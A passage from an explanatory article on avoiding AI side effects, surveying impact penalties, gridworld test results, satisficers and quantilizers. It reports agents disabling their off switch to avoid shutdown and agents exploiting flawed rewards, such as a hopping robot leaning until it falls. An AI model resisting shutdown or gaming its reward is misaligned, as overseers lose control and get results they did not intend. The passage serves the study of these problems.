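Another difficulty is that some effects take time. An agent that puts a vase on the belt hasn't broken it yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing. In one of Turner and colleagues' worlds, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the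 second, so doing nothing is worth 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. To get a realistic penalty, the agent has to compare what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps after each choice. It would still be on if it had disabled the switch, and off if it hadn't.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives a car along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Similarly, a machine that runs a dam could strip the farms in the valley without penalty if the valley would flood whenever the machine stopped work. A better standard would be to keep driving or keep the dam running, but it is hard to define one that fits every task.

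### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents on three of these worlds and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the bad behavior that the world tests for. In the last of the three, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it either into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side, which takes slightly longer. The table gives scores for discounted relative reachability.

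| World | No penalty | Starting state | Never acting | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

A penalty with the wrong comparison state was worse than no penalty in the sushi and vase worlds. In the box world, agents penalized for being unable to return to the comparison state scored 0 whichever comparison state they used, because they received the maximum penalty for moving the box in either direction.

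Turner and colleagues used five worlds and counted how often each design got the best possible outcome:

| Design | Worlds passed | What it failed to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| AUP that looks several steps ahead | 5 | Nothing |
| AUP that counts only decreases | 4 | Disabling the off switch |
| AUP compared with never acting | 4 | Putting the vase back |
| AUP without a model of the world | 4 | Disabling the off switch |
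| AUP compared with the starting state | 3 | Disabling the off switch, stopping a pallet on its way to a person |
| Relative reachability | 3 | Disabling the off switch, putting the vase back |
| No penalty | 2 | Cornering the box, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch |

The version of relative reachability in this test counted only decreases and compared the world with one where the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five with their choices on these two points, so the test is stronger evidence about those choices than about which penalty is better.

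These are old results from very small worlds. In each, the agent could finish the task, or accept being switched off, without causing the side effect. In the Bit Universe, the agent has to do damage and choose where to do it. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the $\beta$ that gave the best true performance in each world. Designers can do that only if they can already measure the side effects they want to prevent.

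### Settling for enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace another idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", meaning it carries out any plan that passes a fixed threshold.

Suppose the agent in the worked example only needs a total of 30. It can burn all ten bits of $a$, use the energy to fill $b$ with 1s, and leave $h$ alone. It can get the same total by burning all ten bits of $h instead and leaving $a$ alone. The original plan, which strips $h$ for a total of 35, also meets the threshold. The rule does not determine which of these plans the agent follows.

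With a higher target, the agent loses the option of sparing $h$:

| Target | Least the agent must burn in $h$ | Most it may burn in $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 10 |
| 33 | 6 | 10 |
| 35 | 10 | 10 |

A modest target therefore removes the agent's need to strip the region but doesn't stop it from doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more worrying example. A satisficer could reliably pass almost any threshold by building a powerful agent that maximises, and it has no reason to reject that plan.

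The agent still needs a rule for choosing among the plans that are good enough. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim to bring the expected result into an acceptable range and use safety criteria to choose among the plans that do so. They can have several measures without combining them into a single score. In our example, the designers could ask for a total of at least 30 and at least nine unburned bits in $h$, and no gain elsewhere could make up for missing the second requirement. If the designers don't know that $h$ matters, they might use a general criterion, such as burning as few bits as possible. That would rule out the plan that burns 15, but the agent has to burn at least ten bits to reach 30, and it could still take all ten from $h$.

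### Sampling from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to choose among good plans without listing what makes them safe. Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of plans, for example the plans people would be likely to follow. It ranks them by utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 1, it imitates people. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to plans people might conceivably try.

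Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. If people would choose plan $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

$$\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose that people in charge of the Bit Universe would strip $h$ once in 1,000 times, and that the plans that strip it have the highest totals. The agent then strips $h$ with these probabilities:

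| Fraction $q$ | Chance that the agent strips $h$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% |

According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions does at most ten times as much expected damage as the base distribution would. Unlike a satisficer, it will also rarely build a maximiser if people rarely would.

All of this depends on the base distribution. If people would fell the forest in one case out of five, and felling it makes the most paperclips, an agent that picks from the top tenth always fells it. This is a serious limitation when people already exploit the region at stake.

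MIRI's summary also says ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A similar problem arises if the agent quantilizes each choice separately. Suppose that at each of ten steps people would burn a bit of $h$ with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. They would burn all ten bits about once in ten billion times. If burning a bit of $h$ always ranks highest, an agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at every step burns all ten for certain. If it picked from the top tenth of whole plans instead, it would burn all ten at most once in a billion times.

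Carey examines when the guarantee holds. Let $k$ be an upper bound on the average damage that people's own plans do to things the utility function leaves out. If the function can only overestimate how good a plan is, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. For example, if $k$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.1, this damage is at most 2 on average. If the top tenth of plans scores 5 points more than the average plan, the quantilizer's true performance is still at least 3 points above the average plan's score.

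The guarantee fails if some plans are better than their scores indicate. Suppose half of people's plans do 100 units of damage to a forest, the other half add trees worth 100 units, and the utility function includes neither effect. The demonstrations look harmless because the average effect is zero. But if the damaging plans score slightly higher, an agent that picks from the top half always does 100 units of damage. Carey proves that only imitating people has any guarantee in such cases.

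He also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks (the robot leaned forward and fell over), and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that used the top hundredth of the demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) similarly argues that an agent that picks at random among high-scoring options may give up a lot of apparent reward but often gets more true reward.

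*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* found that a flawed objective can still be useful to an agent with limited capabilities. It limits those capabilities by a related method, which penalises the agent for moving far from the policies that would be best if it had no information about its designers' particular goal. In the Bit Universe, this method would protect $h$ only if those policies already left $h$ alone.
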